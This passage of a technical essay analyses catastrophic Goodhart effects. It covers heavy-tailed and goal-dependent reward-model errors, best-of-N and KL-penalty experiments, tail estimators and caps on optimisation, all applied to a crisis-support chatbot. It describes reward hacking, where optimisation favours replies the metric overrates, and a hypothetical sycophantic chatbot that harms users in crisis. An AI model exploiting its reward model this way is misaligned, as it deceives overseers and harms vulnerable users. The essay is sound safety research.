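A test of whether real scores follow this pattern used six reward models, which are models trained to score the replies of other models. It covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model answering it, mostly in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Correct responses had higher average scores, and wrong ones often had the larger variance, though one reward model was mostly an exception. The conditions for a turning point therefore seem common on such problems. Whether a system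 reaches that point depends on how close the two variances are.

### When only the tail depends on the goal

An evaluator could discover unequal spreads by measuring errors separately for good and bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in their Theorem 6 that even this check can fail. They construct a goal that is at most 0 and has no lower limit, with −G following an exponential distribution, so the baseline is −1. For every value g of the goal, the discrepancy has mean 0 and the same variance ε². Its upper tail is a power law whose density has the exponent

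4 + 1/(1 − g).

The exponent is 5 for the best candidates, 4.5 for those at the baseline, and close to 4 for very bad ones. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, so the larger a discrepancy is, the more likely it is to come from one of the worst candidates. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the selected candidates falls without limit. This can happen even when the overall correlation is high, because the correlation depends only on ε and can be as close to 1 as we like; with ε = 0.1 it is 0.995.

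The theorem concerns the limit, however, and the average goal value among selected candidates falls extremely slowly, because very bad candidates are rare and their tails are only slightly heavier than those of moderately bad ones. By a rough calculation, the typical value falls like the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. At a threshold of a million standard deviations of the discrepancy, the average is about −3, and fewer than one candidate in 10¹⁸ passes. An average of −10 would require a threshold above 10⁴⁰ standard deviations. Theorem 6 therefore rules out a general guarantee based on means, variances and correlations, but this construction would do little damage at any level of selection that a real system could reach.

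Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case reaches the worst outcome much sooner. The goal is exponential with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. Given the goal, the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x (for x above a minimum η) is

exp( −G((x/η)^(b−1) − 1) ).

For b above 2, this is a light tail for any candidate with a positive goal. Averaged over all candidates, though, the chance is (η/x)^(b−1), a power law. The heavy tail comes entirely from the candidates with a goal near 0, whose discrepancies die out most slowly. Strict selection finds these candidates, and at high thresholds the average goal is approximately

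E[G | M ≥ m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

The goal falls faster when b is larger, which makes the tail lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold of 30, the average goal is 0.006 for b = 2.5, 0.001 for b = 3 and 0.00004 for b = 4. Extreme discrepancies are harder to reach when the tail is lighter, so a candidate that reaches one must have a goal even closer to 0. This explains why the result seems to contradict the idea that heavy tails are more dangerous.

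But the comparison holds the threshold fixed, and a threshold of 30 is far stricter when the tail is light. It keeps about 1 candidate in 900 for b = 3 and 1 in 27,000 for b = 4. If we keep about 1 in 900 in both cases, the average goal is 0.001 for b = 3 and about 1.1 for b = 4, which is slightly above the baseline. For b = 4, the threshold is then only about 10, and candidates with a goal of 9 or more still make up about a tenth of those that pass. An operator usually decides how many candidates to try rather than what score to require, and the heavier tail starts to do harm after fewer candidates.

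### A simulated recommender

In these examples, someone has to choose the form of the dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give an example in which the dependence arises from an ordinary mistake, misestimating how strongly a system influences its users.

The simulated user has an intrinsic preference, the number 0.2. An algorithm recommends a number in each of 100 rounds, starting from 0, and the user replies that the next one should be higher or lower. The algorithm then changes its recommendation by ω/t in that direction, where t is the round number and ω is a step size that the designer chooses. The user's current preference is a weighted average of the intrinsic preference and all recommendations so far, so it drifts towards past recommendations. Satisfaction is high when a recommendation is close to the current preference.

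The goal and the metric use the same formula to measure satisfaction, but they weight the user's intrinsic preference differently. It has the weight of 5 past recommendations in the goal and 50 in the metric. The metric therefore underestimates how easily the user becomes addicted to what the algorithm shows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between metric and goal.

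| Step size chosen to maximise | ω | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.31 | 56,539 |
| The metric | 0.19 | 986 |

Maximising the metric achieves less than 2% of the attainable goal. The discrepancy between the metric and the goal appeared to have a heavy tail, although nobody had put one into the model.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not report the average goal over all the step sizes, so these figures don't establish that the result is below the baseline. Their formula does allow a comparison with an algorithm that ignores the user and recommends 0 every time. The figures fit the formula only if they are averages per round, and on that reading this algorithm would achieve about 3,700, which is better than the optimised algorithm.

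This toy model shows that such a failure is possible, and that a correlation of 0.8 and one wrong parameter are enough to produce it. A test on a fixed set of past data would miss the problem because the algorithm itself changes the user. The model cannot show how often such failures occur in real recommenders, or how large they are. The size of the loss depends on arbitrary choices such as the satisfaction formula, which rewards near-perfect matches very heavily. The model's goal is also questionable, since it counts a user as satisfied when the algorithm has changed what they want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is suggestive but not compelling evidence about practice.

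### Overoptimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the best-known experiments on this problem in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the small models, using both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The scores the large model gave the answers rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising, a pattern they called overoptimisation.

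Kwa and colleagues found this result puzzling because the scores of the open reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed. By their theorems, the goal can rise without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal. They concluded that the error in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably depended on the goal. Strong optimisation may favour features that the reward model overrates and that also make the answer worse. They did not test this explanation, and they note that a stronger search might instead find heavy tails in the open models, or that Gao and colleagues' models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

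The theorems may describe only the limit of extreme optimisation. Before that limit, an independent, light-tailed discrepancy can still cause a large temporary fall, as in the earlier example with a mixture of two normal distributions. A fall from a peak is therefore weak evidence of dependence, much weaker than a fall below the baseline.

Later experiments did find falls of this kind, but only in a narrow area. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, all on the same set of Python programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of the responses was correct less often than the average response. For three of these reward models, best-of-N did harm from N = 2 onwards. The top-scoring response of 32 was correct less often than a random one, by 17.1 percentage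 points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so no rescaling could have made these errors independent of correctness.

Gui and colleagues also found a case in which the effect of optimisation depended on how they presented answers to the reward model. They had Tulu-3 8B score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Correctness did not clearly decline when the model saw each question with its answer. When it saw only the answer, in a different chat format, correctness peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256, and the highest-scoring 1% of answers were worse than average. There was no clear decline when they hid the question but kept the original format, so the change of format may have been partly responsible. The same metric can evidently be safe to optimise in one set-up and not in another,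 so evaluators should test it exactly as the system will use it.

These results suggest that below-baseline harm from reward models occurs but is uncommon on problems with a definite right answer. They offer little guidance on open-ended conversation, where there is no answer key to check replies against.

### Is dependence the main danger?

Much of the theory concentrates on heavy tails, which some readers think is the wrong emphasis. A review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that a metric's errors are unlikely to behave like independent noise in the cases people worry about. A metric usually tracks the goal in the familiar situations people chose it for, and stops tracking it elsewhere. For instance, smiling faces are a reasonable sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still fall for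 a skilfully manipulative one.

The theory's proponents largely accept the premise. Kwa and colleagues write that real reward models seem to violate independence. The post suggests that spreads may be unequal because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. It adds that the link can be favourable, as with formal proofs, where the best candidates may be the easiest to check.

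Kwa and colleagues suggest that researchers might build reward models whose errors are independent of human preferences. They argue that the tails would still need studying, because if those errors were heavy-tailed, strict selection would still bring performance on the true goal back to the baseline. The harm depends on that baseline. If a chatbot was already safe, the operator would have wasted some effort. If the operator was relying on selection to filter out dangerous replies, those replies would return at their original rate.

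The objection is right about harm, though. Every below-baseline result in this section requires dependence, and several hold even when the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Finding that a metric's errors are light-tailed therefore does not show that the metric is safe to optimise.

The two dangers also become hard to separate when the metric is bounded and the goal is not, as with chatbot ratings. A heavy tail of harms then makes the discrepancy both heavy-tailed and dependent on the goal. If users rated the worst conversations poorly, selecting for high ratings would make such harms less common. But training a chatbot on user approval could make them more common if the replies that a person in crisis likes best are sometimes the ones that harm them. To find out which happens, an evaluator has to compare the rate of serious failures among the highest-rated candidates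 with the rate among candidates picked at random.

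## Finding out how heavy the tail is

For a support chatbot, the metric and the goal differ most when the chatbot fails seriously in a crisis. Almost all of that difference is harm, because even a perfect rating is worth only 1.25 units.

Let L = −G be the net harm that a conversation does. Since ξ = M + L and M always lies between 0 and 1.25,

P(L > x) ≤ P(ξ > x) ≤ P(L > x − 1.25).

When x is in the thousands, a shift of 1.25 barely matters, so the upper tail of the discrepancy is the lower tail of the goal. If harm follows a power law, so does the discrepancy, with the same exponent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar remark about algorithms whose test scores have no long tail but whose real effects do. They call it somewhat speculative, because the goal and the discrepancy are then probably not independent and their main theorems don't apply.

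The ratings contain almost no information about the tail of harm, so an evaluator should study how severe the harms are. But a heavy tail of harm does not by itself put harmful conversations at the top of the ratings. A huge discrepancy usually means a huge score when the score has no upper limit, but with a capped rating, a conversation with a discrepancy of 50,000 might be rated 0.84 or 0.1. The evaluator therefore still needs to compare failure rates between top-rated and randomly picked candidates.

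### Conversations and versions

Which tail matters depends on what the operator is choosing between. In best-of-N, the candidates are single replies, so a disastrous reply's discrepancy counts in full. When the operator chooses a version to release, the goal is the average worth of the conversations people will have with it. If a version fails seriously in a fraction p of conversations, and each failure lowers a conversation's worth by 50,000 units, the version's discrepancy is 50,000p, leaving aside ordinary rating errors.

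Suppose that versions have failure rates ranging from 0.5 to 5 per 100,000 conversations. The discrepancy for a single conversation is 50,000 if it fails and 0 otherwise, but the average for a version is between 0.25 and 2.5. Rare disasters in conversations therefore need not produce a heavy tail across versions, because averaging over many users replaces a rare, enormous error with a small one that every version has.

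This remains true if the losses follow a power law, where a loss exceeds x with probability x^(−a), as long as a is above 1. The expected loss is then finite. The actual harm in a given year still depends on luck. If losses are independent, the chance that the average over n conversations exceeds its expected value by a large amount x is roughly n^(1−a) × x^(−a). For a = 2.5 and a million conversations, n^(1−a) is one billionth. Averaging makes extreme years much rarer but leaves the exponent a unchanged.

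A heavy tail across versions needs some further cause, such as failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude. That could happen if a failure requires several safeguards to miss the same crisis and their miss rates multiply. Suppose the median failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the base-10 logarithm of the rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 1 version in 44 then fails in more than 1 conversation per 1,000, which means a discrepancy above 50 units. About 1 in 740 fails in more than 1 conversation per 100, which means a discrepancy above 500.

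A single fault can also affect many users. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and a change in training makes the chatbot agree with whatever the user believes, so that it fails in half of those conversations. The version's failure rate is then 50 per 100,000 and its discrepancy is 25 units. Averaging over more users doesn't help, because they all face the same fault. If 1 version in 100 has the fault, the bad versions form a separate cluster instead of a power law, but a search through a few hundred versions would probably include some of them.

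Finally, the system can change its users, as in the simulated recommender. El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect the risk of a power law to be greater if the algorithm also learns from what those users send back. A short calculation shows how feedback can create a heavy tail. Suppose each harmful conversation leads on average to r more, because the person returns in a worse state. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

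If r were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across versions, the chance that this total exceeds x would be exactly 1/x, which is a power law, even though r never exceeds 1. A test of separate single conversations would count only the first term.

Operators seldom have more than a handful of versions, far too few to estimate a tail. With so few, an evaluator can only ask whether any of these causes is likely to be present. The statistical methods below need hundreds or thousands of values, so in practice they apply to replies and conversations.

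### Plots and the Hill estimator

The simplest diagnostic is a log-survival plot, which shows, for each value x, the logarithm of the share of values above x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail bends downwards, and a heavy tail flattens out. The table shows the slope of the plot for three distributions used earlier.

| Value x | Normal | Exponential | Power law, x^(−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
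| 2 | −2.4 | −1 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −5.2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −10.1 | −1 | −0.25 |

At x = 2 the power law still falls more steeply than the exponential. A slope that keeps shrinking towards zero indicates a heavy tail.

To plot discrepancies, the evaluator has to know the goal. As a shortcut for tasks with checkable answers, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting only the scores of the wrong answers. These all have the same goal value, so their scores differ from their discrepancies by a constant, which moves the line sideways without changing its slope. A second line for the correct answers helps reveal dependence. If the line for wrong answers falls more slowly, high enough scores will belong mostly to wrong answers.

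A quantile plot compares the data with a reference distribution. The evaluator sorts the values and plots each one against the value the reference distribution would have at the same rank. If the reference and the data are both exponential, the points form a straight line. If the data have a heavy tail, the points curve upwards. For example, the value exceeded once in 1,000 draws is 6.9 for the exponential and 16 for the power law in the table. For once in 100,000 draws, the values are 11.5 and 100.

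The Hill estimator turns the tail into a number. Take the k largest values, x₁ to x_k, and the next largest, x_(k+1), and compute

h = (1/k) × [ln(x₁/x_(k+1)) + … + ln(x_k/x_(k+1))].

If the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), then h estimates 1/a. Suppose the four largest harms are 40, 20, 12 and 10 units and the fifth is 8. Dividing each of the four by the fifth and taking logarithms gives 1.61, 0.92, 0.41 and 0.22, so h is 0.79 and the estimated exponent is 1.27. The standard error is about h/√k, or 0.39, so four values are consistent with a wide range of tails. Analysts usually repeat the calculation for many values of k. As the cut-off rises, h should level off for a power law and drift towards zero for a light tail.

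The estimate also depends on where zero is. If we add 10 to all five values, h falls to 0.46 and the exponent rises to 2.2. This matters little for harms measured from a natural zero, but a reward model's scores often have an arbitrary zero.

### How tail estimates mislead

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, used toxicity scores for text from four open language models to test how reliable such estimates are. Zhou fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceeded a high threshold. Its shape parameter is positive for a power law (where it equals 1/a), zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with a fixed upper end.

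In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, only 100 scores lay above the threshold. Adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the estimated shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the apparent effect was almost entirely sampling noise.

Another error came from the scale of the scores. The toxicity classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1, and the fits to these probabilities gave shapes between 0.9 and 1.2. A shape of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. Three of the four fits also failed the goodness-of-fit test. Zhou then converted each probability p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, and raised the threshold to the top 1% of scores. The shapes were then between −0.18 and 0, and all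 four fits passed.

Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, but this holds only on the logit scale. If the logit has an exponential tail, the odds p/(1 − p) have a power-law tail. An evaluator therefore has to choose the scale before fitting anything, and a harm scale should make a value of 2 twice as bad as a value of 1. A classifier's probability doesn't do this, because a score of 0.99 rather than 0.9 may reflect only higher confidence, not greater harm. Nor does a five-point severity scale, which can't record that one outcome was a thousand times worse than another.

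Zhou also calculates how much data a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two shapes near s, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs at least

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + s)² / Δ²

values above the threshold. For s near 0 and Δ = 0.1 this is about 1,570 values, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%. Halving Δ multiplies both figures by four. Even these numbers are minimums, because Zhou's stricter criteria detected a true difference of 0.1 less than half the time with 1,570 values.

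For crises the figures are much larger. If the values above the threshold are serious failures, and these occur once in 100,000 conversations, collecting 1,570 of them would take 157 million conversations per version. By the same approximation, telling a power law with an exponent of 2.5 from an exponential tail would take only about 60 failures, or 6 million conversations, provided that someone can establish how much harm followed each failure.

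The term "heavy-tailed" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies a version of the Hill estimator to reward scores between 0 and 1. It replaces each score r with its gap from the maximum, 1 − r, and assumes that the chance of a gap smaller than u is u^(1/κ). If κ = 2, a tenth of scores lie within 0.01 of the maximum; if κ = 0.5, only 1 in 10,000 do. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, meaning that near-perfect scores are common, which is a different property from large errors being common.

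They use roughly the √N highest scores out of N, so 1,024 responses supply 32 values. They warn that the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses, which would supply at most about 7. Their estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, so an evaluator who pools all prompts could miss a few with unusual tails.

### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues used quantile plots and the Hill estimator on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling also scored 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat.

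The scores were approximately normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on generated text. In the second case, the Hill estimate did not settle on a value, so it gave no sign of a power law. Starling's scores on random text had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Their Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the highest values, which would mean an exponent of 5. Kwa and colleagues regard this case as ambiguous and give more weight to the generated text, which is closer to what a reward model scores in practice.

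Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling score. The best score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. The chat model's probability of producing that sequence is about e^(−1340). This is some evidence that extreme scores are not easy to reach, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

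These measurements are of the reward, M, not its error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They accept that a heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out in the reward, but consider this unusual. In crisis conversations, however, we should expect this cancellation if harm has a heavy tail, because the rating stays between fixed limits. A light-tailed rating is therefore no evidence about the tail of harm.

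### Comparing the top scorers with the average

Gui and colleagues' tail excess is the average true quality of the top-scoring candidates minus the average true quality of all candidates, so it doesn't require fitting a tail. The evaluator generates a set of candidates for each prompt, scores them, and establishes the true quality of every one. The evaluator then takes the difference between the two averages for each prompt and averages those differences over prompts. A negative result means that picking from the top scorers does worse than picking at random.

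The tail excess depends only on the order of the scores, so there is no need to choose a scale for the metric. The size of the top group should match the intended selection. Best-of-N draws mostly on the top 1/N of candidates, so the top 4 of 32 show roughly what happens at N = 8.

In Gui and colleagues' tests, the tail excess was negative only in the 6 of 65 combinations mentioned earlier, all on Python programming problems, where it ranged from −1.4 to −15.7 percentage points of correctness. In those six, best-of-32 scored 4.3 to 17.1 points below the best smaller N. Only one, which used the reward model Eurus-7B, met the strict definition of a rise followed by a fall. Correctness there peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by N = 32.

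The weaker results depend on details of the audit. With the top 2 responses instead of the top 4, a seventh combination, on a set of science questions, became negative. With the top 8, Eurus-7B became very slightly positive. Which model wrote the responses mattered even more. On the programming problems, the tail excess for Eurus-7B was +13.0 points when it scored responses from Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points when it scored responses from Claude 3 Haiku. The other five combinations also changed sign depending on the model. An operator who changes the language model therefore has to repeat the audit, even if the metric stays the same.

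The wrong programs with top scores tended to look more finished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include a description of it. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

They also tested, on held-out data, how well the tail excess predicts where a limit on N would help. Given one case where a limit helps and one where it doesn't, it ranked the two correctly 98% of the time. Ordinary pairwise accuracy was right 97% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error, so it was also a good warning sign on these tasks. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowing the goal, was right only 36% of the time, worse than guessing.

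These failures were common enough for a few hundred prompts per task set to reveal them, but crises require far larger samples. Suppose conversations are worth 0.5 units on average and the top-rated ones −0.95, as for versions A and B in the opening example. The tail excess is then −1.45. If 4 in 100,000 top-rated conversations contain a serious failure, a sample of 1,000 has a 96% chance of containing none. If the comparison sample has none either, the estimated tail excess will be about +0.05, which has the wrong sign. The evaluator would need about 400,000 top-rated conversations with known outcomes to bring the standard error for that group down to 0.5.

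No published study appears to have fitted a tail distribution to the harm done by mental-health chatbots, either across conversations or across versions of a chatbot. Zhou's work on toxicity is the nearest equivalent, but it measures offensive language rather than what happens to a person afterwards. It is therefore an open question whether the harm has a heavy tail, and results from programming problems or toxicity scores cannot answer it.

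### Why a finite sample cannot rule out a heavy tail

More data would narrow the uncertainty without removing it. Gui and colleagues prove a bound for two metrics that work equally well except in the top share δ of their scores. With best-of-N, the expected results for the two metrics differ by at most

(range of the goal) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ (range of the goal) × N × δ.

The defect can affect the outcome only if at least one of the N candidates falls in the top share δ, and the chance of this is at most N × δ.

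Suppose one metric is sound and another fails completely in the top 1 in 100,000 of scores, on a task where answers are simply right or wrong. With N = 32 candidates per prompt, the share of correct answers differs by at most 0.03 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect. At N = 10,000 the difference could reach 9.5 points, and at N = 1,000,000 almost every answer the faulty metric selects comes from the range where it fails. A test with 32 candidates per prompt therefore supports conclusions only for N up to 32.

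The same argument applies to the tail of the discrepancy. If a tiny share π of a metric's normal errors is replaced with errors from a power law, the change is hard to notice up to about N = 1/π. But for a bounded goal, extreme selection now returns the goal to its baseline instead of raising it to its maximum. Halving π doubles the range of N over which the two metrics look alike but doesn't change the final outcome. For any finite data set, some such mixture would fit about as well as the normal distribution does.

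For a crisis service, the bound is less reassuring than it looks, because it also depends on the range of the goal. With N = 8 and δ = 1 in 100,000, a defective reply reaches the user in at most 8 conversations per 100,000, and a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it at least 92% of the time. But if each such reply does 50,000 units of harm, the average loss could be as much as 4 units per conversation, several times the benefit of an ordinary one. Over 10 million conversations, up to 800 people could receive such a reply.

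## Deciding how hard to optimise, and with what limits

A test can show that a metric is reliable only within the range the test covered, so an operator has to limit how far the optimisation goes. Several of the available limits control the average outcome but do little about rare failures.

### When limited optimisation helps

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which unlimited optimisation of an imperfect objective is catastrophic, although limited optimisation can be useful. They study objectives that judge outcomes rather than actions. Their baseline is the best result a system could expect without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that fully optimised an arbitrary objective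 would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and nearly all such arrangements would be bad for people. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold v, which lies between the baseline and the result of fully optimising an arbitrary objective.

They prove that a fully optimised objective can stay above the threshold only if it contains at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

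bits of information about people's preferences. Here s is roughly the value that results from fully optimising an unrelated objective, and p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one chosen outcome. A small p raises the requirement because the objective must then rank many alternatives correctly, in case the best ones turn out to be unattainable.

How alarming this is depends on the parameters. With v = 0.5 and both s and p at one in a million, the bound is 9 million bits, or about a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues have much more extreme values in mind. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so we can't infer anything about similar outcomes from learning that one is bad. A second theorem allows groups of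 outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that the groups are independent. Human preferences are probably much more regular than that, which would make them easier to specify.

Their positive result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from them. Even if an objective can contain only a little information, some objective and some level of optimisation will beat the baseline, as long as the starting policies differ in how good they really are. But not every imperfect metric helps. Very light optimisation changes the expected goal roughly in proportion to the covariance of metric and goal among the starting policies, so a little optimisation helps if that covariance is positive.

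For the two chatbot versions it is negative, because B has the higher rating but the lower worth. If the ratings raise an operator's chance of releasing B from just 50% to 52%, the expected worth falls from −0.23 to −0.25. Optimising gently therefore does not protect against harm when the metric omits the main harm.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model produces reply x with probability Q(x) and the new model with probability P(x), the divergence is

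D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Training then aims to maximise the average of M minus β × D(P‖Q), where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

This works well when the discrepancy ξ is independent of the goal G and has a tail lighter than any exponential. The best trade-off multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β), where M = G + ξ is the metric. This factor splits into e^(G/β) × e^(ξ/β), and because G and ξ are independent, the goal has the same distribution as it would if the metric had no error.

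When the reward has a heavy tail, the average of e^(M/β) is infinite and no best trade-off exists. Suppose that under the starting model the chance of a reward above x is x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1, so the mean reward is 1.67. If we raise the total chance of rewards above t to 1/t and scale down the rest to compensate, rewards above t still average 1.67t. They therefore add about 1.67 to the mean whatever t is, but the divergence is about (1.5 ln t − 1)/t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The same change causes a far larger divergence under a light tail.

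| Reward distribution | Rise in mean reward at t = 100 | Divergence at t = 100 | Rise in mean reward at t = 10,000 | Divergence at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 2.5 | 1.65 | 0.059 | 1.67 | 0.0013 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard normal | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 | 5,000 |

Larger gains also require little divergence under the power law. Raising the chance of a reward above 100 million to 600 in 100 million adds 1,000 to the mean, at a divergence of 0.0002.

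Kwa and colleagues prove the general results:

- **Theorem 1.** For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as we like and a divergence from the original as small as we like.
- **Theorem 2.** For a light-tailed distribution, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a standard normal reward the rise is at most √(2D), so a divergence of 0.0013 allows a rise of 0.05 at most.
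- **Theorem 3.** The first result carries over to language models, which build a text one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text.

None of the three results requires the goal and the discrepancy to be independent. Together they imply that if the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy makes the reward heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while diverging very little from the starting model and serving the goal no better.

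Training won't necessarily find such a model. Kwa and colleagues say these models are only one kind of high scorer, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which might still improve the goal. In the example, the starting model produces a reward above 10,000 only once in 10 billion replies, so training on sampled replies would hardly ever encounter one. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found for the Starling reward model 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, despite a divergence of 13.35. Keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 ordinary replies would result in the same divergence.

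They are less optimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. To make its rare exploits more extreme without exceeding the target, a model must either exploit less often or let the quality of its ordinary replies fall. Once the average reward is large, the model loses less reward by letting quality fall than by exploiting less often. They argue this informally, without a proof.

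For a support chatbot, the KL penalty has another weakness, even when the reward isn't heavy-tailed. The divergence is an average over all replies, so a large change to a rare kind of reply barely affects it. Raising the failure rate from 1 to 4 in 100,000, the difference between versions A and B, requires a divergence of only 0.000025. A limit of 0.1 would allow the rate to reach 1.6 in 100.

A stricter measure of distance can reduce this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to replies that have become many times more likely. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x) under the new model. In the power-law example, it rises from 2.4 at t = 100 to 4.6 at t = 10,000, while the KL divergence falls. With a limit of 0.1 on the Rényi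 divergence, the failure rate could reach about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the original rate but much lower than the 1.6 in 100 possible under the KL limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested both penalties on a small language model, after stretching the reward scores to give them heavier tails. They scored the results with a stronger reward model that they had not used in training. These scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The pattern was similar when the trained model searched for nonsense strings that a reward model overrates. However, the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so using the same β for both made the Rényi penalty stronger. This may explain part of the difference. The scores came from a reward model, so these experiments do not show how people would have rated the results.

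### Limits on the number of candidates

Best-of-N picks one of N replies sampled from the starting model, so it can make no reply more than N times as likely as before. The KL penalty has no such limit. If 1 reply in 100,000 is a serious failure, best-of-4 returns a serious failure at most 4 times in 100,000. This bound holds whatever the tail of the discrepancy and however the discrepancy depends on the goal. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 from the starting model, but a KL limit of 0.64 alone would allow a failure rate of almost 8 in 100.

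This guarantee is only as good as the starting rate. For version A, which is worth 0.5 per conversation, a doubling of the failure rate would cancel the whole benefit. An operator who relied on this bound alone could therefore not go beyond N = 2, unless selection also improved ordinary replies. (This treats each conversation as a single reply.)

Zhang and colleagues also bound how far best-of-N can inflate the score. They assume that the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale and a smaller θ allows a heavier tail. The average winning score then grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). The table shows the score that one candidate in N exceeds for four score distributions with different tails. The power law's tail is too heavy for their theorem to apply, and its scores grow like N^0.4.

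| Tail of the score | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (θ = 2) | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential (θ = 1) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| e^(−√x) (θ = 1/2) | 5.3 | 48 | 191 |
| Power law, x^(−2.5) | 2.5 | 16 | 251 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under their assumption, but their bound applies to the metric, not the goal. In the earlier example with two bell curves, scores grow as slowly as in the first row, yet strict selection still picks candidates far worse than random ones.

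An evaluator can find a suitable N for a particular metric by measuring the goal at each N, which requires only one pool of scored candidates. Suppose that five answers, ordered from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. If we draw N of the five at random and keep the one with the highest score, the chance of a right answer is 0.4 for N = 1, 0.5 for N = 2, 0.4 for N = 3, 0.2 for N = 4 and 0 for N = 5, so the best cap for this pool is N = 2.

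Part of the apparent advantage of a cap chosen this way may be luck, so Gui and colleagues split the prompts of each task set into two halves. If the tail excess on one half was negative, they set the cap at the N that did best on that half. Otherwise, they left N at 32. They then measured the gain on the other half, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. Compared with always using N = 32, the caps raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations of reward model and task set, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations with a negative tail excess. A softer rule, which favours high-ranked answers without always taking the top one, did about as well.

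This procedure can easily miss serious failures. If neither half contains one, it will choose the N that gives the best ordinary replies. The N-fold bound still holds, but using it requires an estimate of the starting failure rate.

### Adjusting selection to the scores

A fixed cap treats every prompt alike. Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, instead adjusts the strength of selection to each prompt. It generates N replies, scores them from 0 to 1 and picks one at random, giving a reply with score r the weight

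[1 + (α − 1) r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

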